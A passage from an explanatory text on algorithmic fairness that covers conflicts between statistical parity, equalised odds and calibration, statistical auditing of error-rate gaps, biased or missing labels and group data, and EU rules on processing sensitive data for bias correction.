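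*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the conflict with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer inspection. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. In each cell below, the first figure is for experienced workers and the second for young ones.

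| Preselection rule | TPR | FPR | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to repayment | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Equalised odds | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| Statistical parity and equal TPR | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |

The first rule satisfies every criterion but doesn't predict who will repay. The second treats people with the same outcome alike, and selects a larger share of experienced workers than of young ones because more of them repay. The third selects equal shares of both groups, but young workers who won't repay are more than twice as likely to be selected as experienced workers who won't.

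The conflict matters most where nobody knows the true outcomes. According to Bargh and colleagues, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for checking whether official profiling selects groups in proportion to their size, which is equivalent to statistical parity. Investigators have applied such a check to the selection of students for reviews of their government grants. The check is practical because it doesn't require outcome data. But if base rates differ, a useful selection rule that passes the check must have unequal error rates, which the check can't detect. Bargh and colleagues recommend examining base rates before enforcing statistical parity.

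Statistical parity always conflicts with calibration when groups have different base rates, while the other conflicts have exceptions. A calibrated score averages to the base rate in each group, so these groups can't have the same average score.

Equalised odds and accuracy parity are easier to reconcile. Accuracy is *p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · (1 − FPR), so under equalised odds the gap in accuracy is (*p*₁ − *p*₂) · (TPR − (1 − FPR)). The gap disappears when TPR = 1 − FPR, which means that the false negative rate equals the false positive rate. The original classifier for groups A and B has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, so its accuracy is 80% in both. If its TPR were 90% and its FPR stayed at 20%, its accuracy would be 85% in A and 82% in B. A useful classifier can meet this condition, but the required threshold may be a poor choice if one type of error is much worse than the other.

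### Calibration with a single error constraint

Since calibration rules out balance for both classes, a natural compromise is to keep calibration and equalise only the rate of the more harmful error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues analyse this compromise in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), where they extend the two error rates to scores. The generalised FPR is *x*, the average score of people with a negative outcome. The generalised FNR is 1 − *y*, where *y* is the average score of people with a positive outcome.

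For a calibrated score, the equation above fixes the ratio between these two rates at the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), so the two rates improve or worsen together. Each group therefore has a single scale of quality, which runs from perfect scores to a score that gives everyone the base rate. Equalising one error rate means moving the groups along their scales until that rate matches. If nobody can improve the scores of the worse-off group, matching requires making the other group's scores less informative.

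Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information at random. With probability α, the algorithm returns the group's base rate instead of a score based on the person's record. This preserves calibration because people chosen at random from the group have, on average, that rate of positive outcomes.

Suppose people with a positive outcome have an average score of 0.8 in group A and 0.9 in group B, so the generalised FNRs are 0.2 and 0.1. If B's base rate is 0.2, giving everyone in B that score would produce a generalised FNR of 0.8. To raise B's rate from 0.1 to 0.2, the algorithm must set α, the share of B given the base rate in place of their own scores, to (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or one in seven. Suppose the algorithm equalises the generalised FPR instead, which is 0.2 in A and 0.025 in B. B's rate reaches 0.2 only if everyone in B receives the base rate, which removes all the information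 that distinguished people in B. If A's rate were any higher, no calibrated score for B could match it.

Pleiss and colleagues found both easy and impossible cases in real data:

- **Income:** Equalising the generalised FNR between women and men was possible, but it increased the gap in the generalised FPR.
- **Heart disease:** The two age groups already had nearly the same total cost of errors, with a missed case counting three times as much as a false alarm. Equalising the cost therefore required little change, though the groups could still suffer different kinds of error.
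- **COMPAS:** Equalising the generalised FPR was impossible. To match the rate for Black defendants, the scores for white defendants would have to be less informative than the base rate alone.

"On Fairness and Calibration" criticises its own method for harming one group without helping the other and for deciding at random whose information to ignore. A fairer way to choose those people might answer the second objection, but not the first. As long as both groups' scores must be calibrated and the worse one can't improve, no method can equalise the chosen error rate with fewer errors. If base rates differ, calibrated scores can satisfy two different error constraints only if they are perfect. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the most useful change in the COMPAS case would be better data or features for predicting the outcomes of Black defendants.

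### Why ordinary training favours calibration

A developer who does nothing about fairness still tends to end up on the calibration side of this conflict. Developers ordinarily train a model to minimize its average loss, such as the squared difference between score and outcome. Suppose some people in group B have a score of 0.3 but 40% of them have the positive outcome. Raising their scores to 0.4 would reduce their average squared loss by 0.01, the square of the calibration error. A model whose loss is already close to the minimum therefore can't be badly miscalibrated for many people.

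Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turn this into a general bound. They compare a model's loss with the loss of the best possible score, which uses all the features and the person's group. With squared loss, the average calibration gap is at most four times the square root of the difference between the two losses. If the difference is 0.0001, for example, the average gap is at most 4 percentage points.

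The guarantee requires enough data, a model flexible enough to approximate the best score, and features that reveal group membership wherever it helps predict the outcome. It is also weaker for small groups. With the same excess of 0.0001, a group that makes up 1% of the population could have an average gap of up to 20 points. Multicalibration addresses such cases by enforcing approximate calibration on many groups at once.

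Liu and colleagues also prove that people with the same outcome can get different average scores depending on their group, however well the score is trained. If a score is as accurate as possible, the groups' average scores for an outcome differ from the overall average for that outcome by at least *C* · *Q* on average. Here *Q* is the average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall rate, and *C* is the share of the variation in outcomes that the features and the group can't explain. For groups A and B, *Q* is 15 points, so if *C* is 60%, the average difference is at least 9 points. More training data can't reduce this minimum, because it comes from the base rates and the limits of the features.

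Researchers trained a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, to predict who earned more than $50,000 in a data set of 48,842 people. The scores were close to calibrated by race and by gender, meaning that within each group, the share of people who earned more than $50,000 roughly matched the predicted probability. Leaving the group out of the features made the scores only slightly less calibrated. With more training examples, the difference in calibration between races approached zero, but the difference in scores between people of different races with the same outcome did not shrink.

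Calibration is weak evidence that a developer took care over fairness, since accurate prediction tends to produce it. A score that gives every member of a group the group's base rate is calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues argue that calibration is an adequate standard only where people would be content with ordinary machine learning and plenty of data.

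### How much room a tolerance leaves

The theorems above demand exact equality, and few people who use these criteria do. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. If calibration and both balance conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most *f*(ε), or people with a positive outcome score at least 1 − *f*(ε) on average in both groups. The function is

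*f*(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + ¾).

The tolerance *f* shrinks to zero with the error ε, but slowly. An error of 1% makes *f* about 0.11, and an error of 5% makes it about 0.32. At 5%, the theorem excludes only cases where the base rates differ by more than 32 percentage points and the average score of people with a positive outcome is below 0.68 in one of the groups.

The exact relationship is stricter than this bound suggests. For calibrated scores, Matsui Smola and Smola derive

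(*p*₁ − *p*₂) · (1 − (*y*₁ − *x*₁)) = *p*₂ · (*y*₁ − *y*₂) + (1 − *p*₂) · (*x*₁ − *x*₂).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two violations of balance. On the left, *y*₁ − *x*₁ measures how well the score separates people with different outcomes in the first group. If it separates them poorly, the weighted average must be nearly as large as the difference in base rates. The COMPAS base rates are 12 points apart, so a calibrated score with a separation of 0.25 has violations that average 9 points. Keeping both violations within 5 points requires a separation of at least 0.58.

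Yes-or-no classifications leave more room. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, examined how much. For equalised odds with accuracy parity, they calculate the share of all combinations of FPR and FNR that are feasible when each criterion may miss equality by up to γ and the base rates differ by Δ:

4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ².

Let γ be the tolerance and Δ the difference in base rates. The band contains the combinations of false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) that differ by no more than 2γ/Δ. With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, it covers 75% of all combinations. If the base rates are only 10 points apart, it covers all of them, and the formula for its area no longer applies below that difference. But the band also includes combinations that no available model can reach, and classifiers that do worse than guessing.

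Bell and colleagues found no such formula for FPR, FNR and PPV, so they counted the feasible combinations on a grid with steps of one percentage point. Allowing differences of up to 10 points between groups raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations were still feasible when the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially if both rates were near 50%.

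The COMPAS base rates show what such a compromise can look like. These figures satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups, and no rate differs by more than 5 points:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| TPR | 50% | 55% |
| FPR | 28% | 23% |
| PPV | 65% | 60% |

A combination can be mathematically possible and still be a poor target. The second column requires a slightly better predictor than COMPAS, which flags only 52% of white defendants with a new arrest at an FPR of 23%. The first column requires a worse predictor than COMPAS. A court could reach a TPR of 50% with an FPR of about 25% by using ProPublica's threshold for some Black defendants, chosen at random, and the high-risk threshold for the rest. The PPV would then be 68%, which is outside the tolerance, so the court would have to detain more Black defendants needlessly to comply.

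Bell and colleagues also looked for compromises in five real data sets. For each of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a demographic attribute, they tested whether some selection of *k* people, 30% of them false positives, could approximately equalise FPR, FNR and PPV. They found at least one workable *k* in 29 cases. They found none for a German examination in Ukraine, where the base rate was 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. In American data on travel time, the base rates of racial groups differed by 21 points but were closer to 50%, and selections of 5% to 55% of the people worked.

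The 29 successes out of 32 are weaker evidence than they seem. The search used the true outcomes to choose whom to select, so it proves only that a suitable set of people exists. Bell and colleagues leave open whether anyone could train a model to find them. Some of the successes are also nearly automatic. In a diabetes data set, 90% of women and 45% of men had the positive outcome, yet the search succeeded when selecting 5% to 10% of patients. Selecting 5% of patients at 70% precision gives an overall TPR of about 6% and an FPR of about 4%. The classifier misses almost everyone who is ill, and with rates this low it is easy to keep the groups within a few points of each other.

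Tolerances are therefore most useful when base rates are close or predictions are good. Dividing the population more finely makes them less useful. A group's base rate lies between the highest and lowest base rates of its subgroups, so the largest difference in base rates between subgroups is at least as large as the difference between the original groups.

Another option is to drop one of the conflicting criteria. Someone who mainly wants to avoid missed cases can equalise the TPR and the PPV and accept unequal FPRs. Bell and colleagues cite work by Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, who equalised FNRs in four public-policy problems without lowering the PPV. Chouldechova's identity permits equal TPRs and PPVs when base rates differ, but the FPRs must then differ in proportion to each group's odds of a positive outcome, so the whole difference in error rates falls on people with a negative outcome.

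### Why no finite checklist is enough

The conflicts so far concern particular combinations of criteria, but the checklist theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola applies to *any* finite list, even one whose criteria are compatible and all hold exactly. In the theorem, a criterion requires some quantity to have the same average in both groups. For statistical parity, that quantity is 1 for everyone classified as positive and 0 for everyone else. Equalised odds compares the groups in a similar way, but among people with the same outcome.

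A list of criteria always leaves something out. Suppose the only criterion is equal average income. In one group, a third of the people earn 1 unit, a third earn 2 and a third earn 3. In the other, 40% earn 1 unit, 20% earn 2 and 40% earn 3. Both groups average 2 units, so they meet the criterion, even though the second has a smaller share of people earning 2.

The general argument works the same way. Suppose two identical groups are compared on *m* criteria, and the people in one group are divided into *m* + 2 types according to their features. The proportions of the types in that group can change as long as they still add up to 100% and the *m* averages stay the same. These conditions give *m* + 1 linear equations for *m* + 2 unknown changes, so there is always a solution in which some of the changes are not zero. If the changes are small enough, no proportion becomes negative. The two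 groups then have different proportions of the types but still meet all *m* criteria.

The paper also identifies a test that the groups fail. It represents the difference between the groups' data as a vector and each criterion as a direction in the same space. The groups pass a criterion when its direction is at right angles to the difference. If they pass every criterion on the list, a test in the direction of the difference itself still detects it. Adding this test to the list leaves the longer list with the same weakness. Equal base rates don't remove this weakness, although they do remove the obstacle in the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues.

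The theorem counts a list of criteria as certification only if it guarantees that the two groups' data have exactly the same distribution. It also assumes that the data can take infinitely many values. If they can take only *d* values, *d* − 1 well-chosen criteria are enough. Fewer criteria can also be enough for someone who cares only about a limited class of differences. For example, equal averages of *d* recorded features guarantee equal averages of every weighted sum of them. The framework covers two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and excludes ideas of fairness that concern individuals or causes.

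An infinite list of criteria can also miss differences between groups if all the criteria depend on the same information. Calibration sets a separate requirement at every possible score, but it uses only scores and outcomes. Matsui Smola and Smola show that two groups can have the same base rates, the same score distributions and the same error rates at every threshold, and still differ in features that the score doesn't use.

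In practice, a few criteria can capture most of the difference between two groups. Matsui Smola and Smola measured how much of the squared distance between the groups' data remained after they applied the criteria that captured the most variation in the pooled data. For Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, 10% remained after 2 criteria. Reaching the same level took 12 criteria for men and women in the income data, and 30 for white and non-white respondents in Californian census data. However, these criteria are mathematical combinations of features and needn't resemble equal error rates or anything else a court or bank would recognise as fairness.

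## Measuring the gaps between groups

The identities above hold exactly for any set of counts. But an auditor has records of only some of the people a classifier will be used on, and chance alone can create a gap in that sample or hide a real one. More records reduce this problem, but they don't help if the recorded outcomes are wrong, if outcomes are known only for some kinds of people, or if nobody recorded who belongs to which group.

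### From counts to intervals

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Count the true and false positives and negatives in each group, using people whose records played no part in training the model or setting its threshold.
2. Calculate each rate from its own denominator.
3. Attach an interval to each rate.
4. Subtract one group's rate from the other's and attach an interval to the difference.

For a rate *r* measured on *n* people, the standard error, or typical sampling error, is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors above and below the estimate. *n* is the rate's denominator, so for an FPR it counts only the group's negatives (people with a negative outcome). With 100 negatives and an FPR of 20%, the standard error is 4 points and the interval is about ±8 points. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many negatives.

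To get the standard error of a difference, square the two groups' standard errors, add them and take the square root. ProPublica had 1,795 Black and 1,488 white defendants without a new arrest, so its gap of 21 points in FPR has a 95% interval of about 18 to 25 points. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Smaller gaps need far more data:

| FPRs to tell apart | Negatives needed in each group |
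|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,100 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is much harder to measure when the outcome is rare. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and an auditor wants to tell a TPR of 80% in one group from 75% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, using a test that wrongly reports a gap 5% of the time when the rates are equal, the auditor needs about 1,100 patients with the disease in each group. That requires sampling about 110,000 people from each group.

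A large sample from the majority group can't make up for a small sample from the minority group. For example, an auditor might have unlimited data on a majority group with a false positive rate of 20%, but only 100 negatives from the minority group. The minority's true false positive rate would have to reach about 33% for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

Checking whether the two groups' intervals overlap is a poor substitute for the fourth step. With 1,100 negatives in each group, the intervals around 20% and 24.5% overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 8 percentage points, which excludes zero. The simple formula fails for rates near 0% or 100%. If a group has no false positives among 100 negatives, the formula gives an interval of zero width, while an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 3.6% for the true FPR.

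### Why the largest gap exaggerates

Audits that cover many groups often report the gap between the highest and lowest rates. This gap tends to overstate the disparity, because sampling error has usually raised the highest observed rate and lowered the lowest. Suppose ten groups all have a true FPR of 20%, and the auditor has 100 negatives from each. The true gap is zero, but the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 12 points on average.

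| Number of groups, all with a true FPR of 20% | Expected gap, 100 negatives each | Expected gap, 1,000 negatives each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 9.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 12.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 14.9 points | 4.7 points |

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two groups were chosen in advance, so it is misleading when they are the highest and lowest of many. If every group has 100 negatives and the same true error rate, two groups chosen in advance would differ by more than 11 points in only 5% of samples, but the highest and lowest of ten would differ by that much in more than half. For ten groups, the gap between the highest and lowest is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 18 points.

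In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six ways of summarising differences among many groups, including the gap and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates and the average distance from the mean. All six overstated the true disparity in simulations. This overstatement can distort comparisons between attributes. A model whose error rates vary equally by age and by language will look worse by language if the same people fall into 40 language groups but 15 age groups.

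For one summary, the variance of the groups' rates, the size of the exaggeration is known:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

The correction is to subtract an estimate of the last term and report zero if the result is negative. Suppose the ten groups' observed FPRs have a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 25, and each group's sampling variance is 4², or 16. That leaves an estimated true variance of 9, or a standard deviation of 3 points. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954 for a different problem.

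Putting an interval around the corrected figure is harder. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the original one and recalculates the figure each time. But the original sample already contains sampling error, and drawing from it again adds a second layer of about the same size. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap sample. They tested this on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance:

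| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal size | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal size | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal size | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal size | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then trained a model on the 1994 census income data often used in fairness studies. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test set, and people over 85 made up 0.1%, or about 15 people. Without a correction, the TPR seemed to differ between racial groups and between age groups, because both intervals excluded zero. With the double correction, both intervals included zero.

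An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the rates are equal, and in this case it mostly reflects how little data the smallest groups provide. An auditor also can't tell from the variance which group the model serves badly, so they still need each group's rate and its interval.

### Testing a gap against a tolerance

Auditors often compare a single estimate of the gap with a fixed limit, such as 10 percentage points, regardless of group size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this raises false alarms about small groups and misses real disparities in large ones, and replaces the fixed limit with a test that adapts to the sample size. The paper deals mainly with statistical parity, but the same test can compare false positive rates if the auditor first removes everyone whose actual outcome is positive.

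The method counts the people classified positive and negative, both in the group and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the ordinary large-sample interval. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which first treats every combination of the four underlying proportions as equally likely, then updates on the data and draws many plausible values of the gap. If a range containing 95% of these values excludes zero, the test reports a disparity.

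The same approach shows when a group is too small for any test to be useful. If a classifier rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the test can detect a disadvantage, because 35 people drawn at random from all applicants would all be rejected about 2.5% of the time. Groups defined by several attributes at once are the most likely to be too small.

A significance test only checks whether the gap is exactly zero. With a million negatives in each group, a gap of 0.2 points would be significant, though few people would care about it. Comparing the whole confidence interval with a tolerance chosen beforehand is more useful. The classifier passes if the interval lies inside the tolerance and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise, the auditor needs more data. If the tolerance is 5 points and the observed FPR is 20% in both groups, the classifier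 still needs about 490 negatives per group to pass.

The way a gap is measured can change whether a fairness method appears to work. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied one method of adjusting decisions in eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending and education, and measured the largest gap between groups in the share classified positive. The method appeared to fail in 5 of the 14 combinations of model and data that had a large initial gap. Each of these five results reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or set the thresholds on data held back from training.

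### Differences, ratios and worst cases

Even with perfect data, auditors can disagree about which of several classifiers is fairest, because they summarise the groups' rates in different ways. Consider three invented systems and the FPR of each in four groups:

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPRs in the four groups | 1%, 1%, 1%, 5% | 6%, 6%, 8%, 8% | 20%, 20%, 24%, 24% |
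| Largest difference | 4 points | **2 points** | 4 points |
| Largest ratio | 5 | 1.3 | **1.2** |
| Highest rate | **5%** | 8% | 24% |

A different system scores best on each summary. Yet every group has a lower false positive rate under System 1 than any group has under System 2, and System 3 is worse still for every group. The difference and the ratio measure only inequality, so a system can score well on either by making many mistakes in every group. The highest rate avoids this, but it leaves out the other groups' rates.

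Ratios are most useful when errors are rare. In face recognition, the false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts as the same person. If it is 0.01% in one group and 0.1% in another, the difference is 0.09 percentage points, but the second group's rate is ten times as high. But ratios are also unstable when errors are rare. If a group has 100 negatives and each has a 1% chance of being a false positive, there is a 37% chance of observing no false positives, and a ratio with that group's rate in the denominator is infinite or undefined.

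A ratio also depends on whether it compares true positive rates (TPRs) or false negative rates (FNRs). If two groups have TPRs of 98% and 99%, the ratio of their TPRs is close to 1, but their FNRs are 2% and 1%, a ratio of 2. The difference is 1 percentage point in both cases.

Confusing the difference between selection rates with their ratio can change whether an employer passes a fairness test. Under the American "four-fifths rule" for employment, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. Ferrara and colleagues cite the rule as an example of a limit of 0.2 on the *difference* between selection rates. An employer who selects 10% of one group and 5% of another would meet that limit, with a difference of 0.05, but fail the actual rule because the ratio is 0.5.

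Face recognition researchers have proposed several ways to summarize how false match rates and false non-match rates (the shares of genuine pairs that a system rejects) vary between groups. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes one that uses the largest difference between groups and another that uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Like a ratio, the Gini index is a relative measure. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 has set rules for reporting such variation since 2024.

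*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) evaluates face recognition models with a range of common metrics across several divisions into groups, and proposes a Fairness Disagreement Index to measure how inconsistent the resulting fairness assessments are. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports on research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which concludes that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in these systems. Anyone who can choose the metric after seeing the results can therefore often choose the conclusion, so auditors should choose the metric in advance and publish the error rate for each group.

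The measured gap depends on the choice of threshold as much as on how the error rates are summarised. Some face recognition studies choose a separate threshold for each group to maximise its accuracy, then compare the accuracies. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports these figures only for comparison with older work and warns that they make a system look fairer than it is. A passport gate normally applies one threshold to everyone, so if the system gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers in one group, that group has more false matches. Testing with separate thresholds removes this difference from the results. The ISO standard recommends a common threshold.

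### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All of these methods treat the recorded outcome as correct. If outcomes are recorded wrongly more often for one group, a larger sample makes the estimated gap more precise but does not correct the error.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health costs as a proxy for illness. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied it at a large hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so an audit based on costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8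 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Costs understated how ill Black patients were because about $1,800 less per year was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. The comparison relied on the hospital's records of chronic conditions, which are probably imperfect too, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

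Hiring data rarely include a good measure of who deserved an interview. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) instead uses data from an earlier audit study, in which researchers sent employers invented résumés that differed in one attribute but were otherwise comparable. The study covered 40,208 résumés sent to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Because the age groups were equally qualified by design, the paper attributes the gap to age.

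Sariola and colleagues give an example of how an FPR can hide such discrimination. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older applicants got no callback, and a classifier selected 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones for a callback. The FPRs are 30% and 20%. Suppose also that, without age discrimination, 20 more younger applicants would have got no callback, and the classifier selected 15 of them. Another 20 older applicants would have got a callback, and the classifier selected 15 of them too. Without the discrimination, the younger group's FPR would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and the older group's would be 5 out of 80, or about 6%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to about 31, although the classifier's decisions are the same.

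Sariola and colleagues tested this with classifiers that learned from the employers' decisions. One common remedy is to delete older applicants without a callback from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate. When they judged the resulting model by the employers' original decisions, the false positive rate was 3.1 points higher for older applicants, so the model seemed to favour them slightly. They then estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chances, and changed some of the recorded decisions until the callback rates in the test data were equal. Judged by these repaired decisions, the same model favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points, and a neural network favoured them by 9.5 points.

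Using repaired decisions for training as well cut the gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points. This comparison somewhat favors the method, since the same procedure produced both the training labels and the evaluation labels. The paper's text also says the procedure changes decisions in which age was decisive, but the printed algorithm changes the rejections of older applicants with the *smallest* estimated age effect. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the exact figures are doubtful. The broader point doesn't depend on them, because the experiment itself established that the employers' decisions were biased.

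Most employers can't run an audit study on the applicants they receive, who may differ in qualifications as well as age. Sariola and colleagues simulated such a difference by making Spanish speakers much more common among the younger applicants. The gap they measured for one neural network then ranged from 11 points in favour of older applicants to 27 points in favour of younger ones, depending on which decisions they used.

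### When outcomes exist only for some people

A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it releases the defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem. The missing outcomes can create a gap in measured error rates between two groups that the classifier treats identically.

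Suppose groups E and F each have 1,000 defendants, half with a 10% risk of a new arrest and half with a 40% risk. A tool flags everyone with a 40% risk. In each group, 750 people would have no new arrest and the tool flags 300 of them, so the true false positive rate (FPR) is 40%. The court releases all the low-risk defendants. It also releases a randomly chosen half of the high-risk defendants in group E and a randomly chosen fifth of those in group F.

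| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| True FPR | 40% | 40% |
| Released defendants without a new arrest | 600 | 510 |
| Of these, flagged by the tool | 150 | 60 |
| Observed FPR | 25% | 12% |

The tool seems more lenient towards group F, which the court treats more harshly. If a developer equalised the observed rates by flagging more of group F, about 75 low-risk people would get a flag and the group's true FPR would rise to 49%. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) prove that, under certain conditions, correcting a classifier on such data leaves it unfair to the groups that the original decisions disadvantaged. They found this pattern in New York's stop-and-frisk records, which contain outcomes only for people the police stopped.

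Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a partial solution, called contraction, for cases that courts assign to judges at random. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and an evaluator wants to test a tool that would release 800. The tool ranks the 900 by risk and rejects the 100 with the highest scores. The outcomes of the remaining 800 are on record, so the evaluator can compare their arrests with those under judges who release 80% of defendants. Contraction doesn't provide an FPR, because nobody knows how many of the detained defendants would have avoided arrest if released.

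Kallus and Zhou instead give more weight to people in the data who resemble those missing from it. This requires information about the whole population, and it works only if the recorded features account for how the decision maker selected people. A lender can get the missing data more directly by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. A court can't easily do the same with defendants it considers dangerous.

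### When group membership is missing

Many organisations don't record race or ethnicity. Auditors in the United States often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods to give a probability for each racial group. They can then assign each person to the most likely group, or count each person in every group, weighted by the probabilities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) compare the two approaches in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

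In this example, an auditor knows each loan applicant's neighbourhood but not their race. Each of two neighbourhoods has 1,000 applicants. In the first, 80% are Black and 20% white, and the bank approves 40% of applications. In the second, 20% are Black and 80% white, and the bank approves 70%. At least two scenarios are consistent with these figures. In one, the bank approves Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood at equal rates. In the other, it approves 35% of Black and 60% of white applicants in the first neighbourhood, and 50% and 75% in the second.

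| Gap in approval rates, white minus Black | No difference within areas | Difference within areas |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 18 points | 34 points |
| Assigning the most likely group | 30 points | 30 points |
| Weighting by probability | 18 points | 18 points |

The auditor's data are the same in both scenarios, so no calculation from them can distinguish the two. Weighting gives the right answer only if race makes no difference to approval among people with the same proxy value. Chen and colleagues prove that its error depends on the association between race and approval that remains among such people. In American mortgage data, with location as the proxy, they found that assignment generally overstated the gap by an amount that varied with the cut-off, while weighting tended to understate it. The example concerns approval rates, but the same problem affects FPRs when the auditor knows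 the outcomes but not the groups.

*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) provides formulas for estimating how large the error could be under different assumptions about the accuracy of the group probabilities. It finds the error fairly small for BISG and for a version that also uses first names, but warns that it can be substantial if the average probabilities differ much from the groups' true shares.

### What EU law allows

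Asking people which group they belong to avoids these errors, but European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. As van Bekkum (2024) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, the EU's AI Act originally addressed this conflict with an exception in Article 10(5). The exception covered only "providers", the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

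The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened the exception. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, a new Article 4a replaced Article 10(5) on 27 July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems may still use special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Organisations that use high-risk systems, and those that develop or use other AI systems and models, may now do so too if the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a does not require these additional organisations to look for bias.

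All of them must meet the same six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- It doesn't transmit the data to other parties or let them access it.
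- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended allowing such processing only where strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict necessity test.

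Two of the conditions could make audits harder. The ban on access by other parties may prevent a company from giving the data to an outside auditor, and the duty to delete the data may mean the company has to collect it again to check whether a gap has returned. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 4a* page doesn't list sex or age as special categories, so an organisation doesn't need this exception to compare error rates between men and women, though the ordinary rules on personal data still apply.

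## Equalising error rates by adjusting decisions after training

An organisation that finds a gap in error rates may be unable to retrain the classifier, for example because it bought the system from another company. Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes some of its decisions, using a different rule for each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed the best-known method of this kind in the paper that introduced equalised odds. The organisation sets the rules using a sample of people whose groups, outcomes and scores (or classifications) are recorded. It then needs only a new person's group and the model's output to apply them.

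### Reversing some decisions at random

Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 80% in group A, and an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 70% in group B. Each group is a point on a graph with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, while equal opportunity requires only that they have the same TPR.

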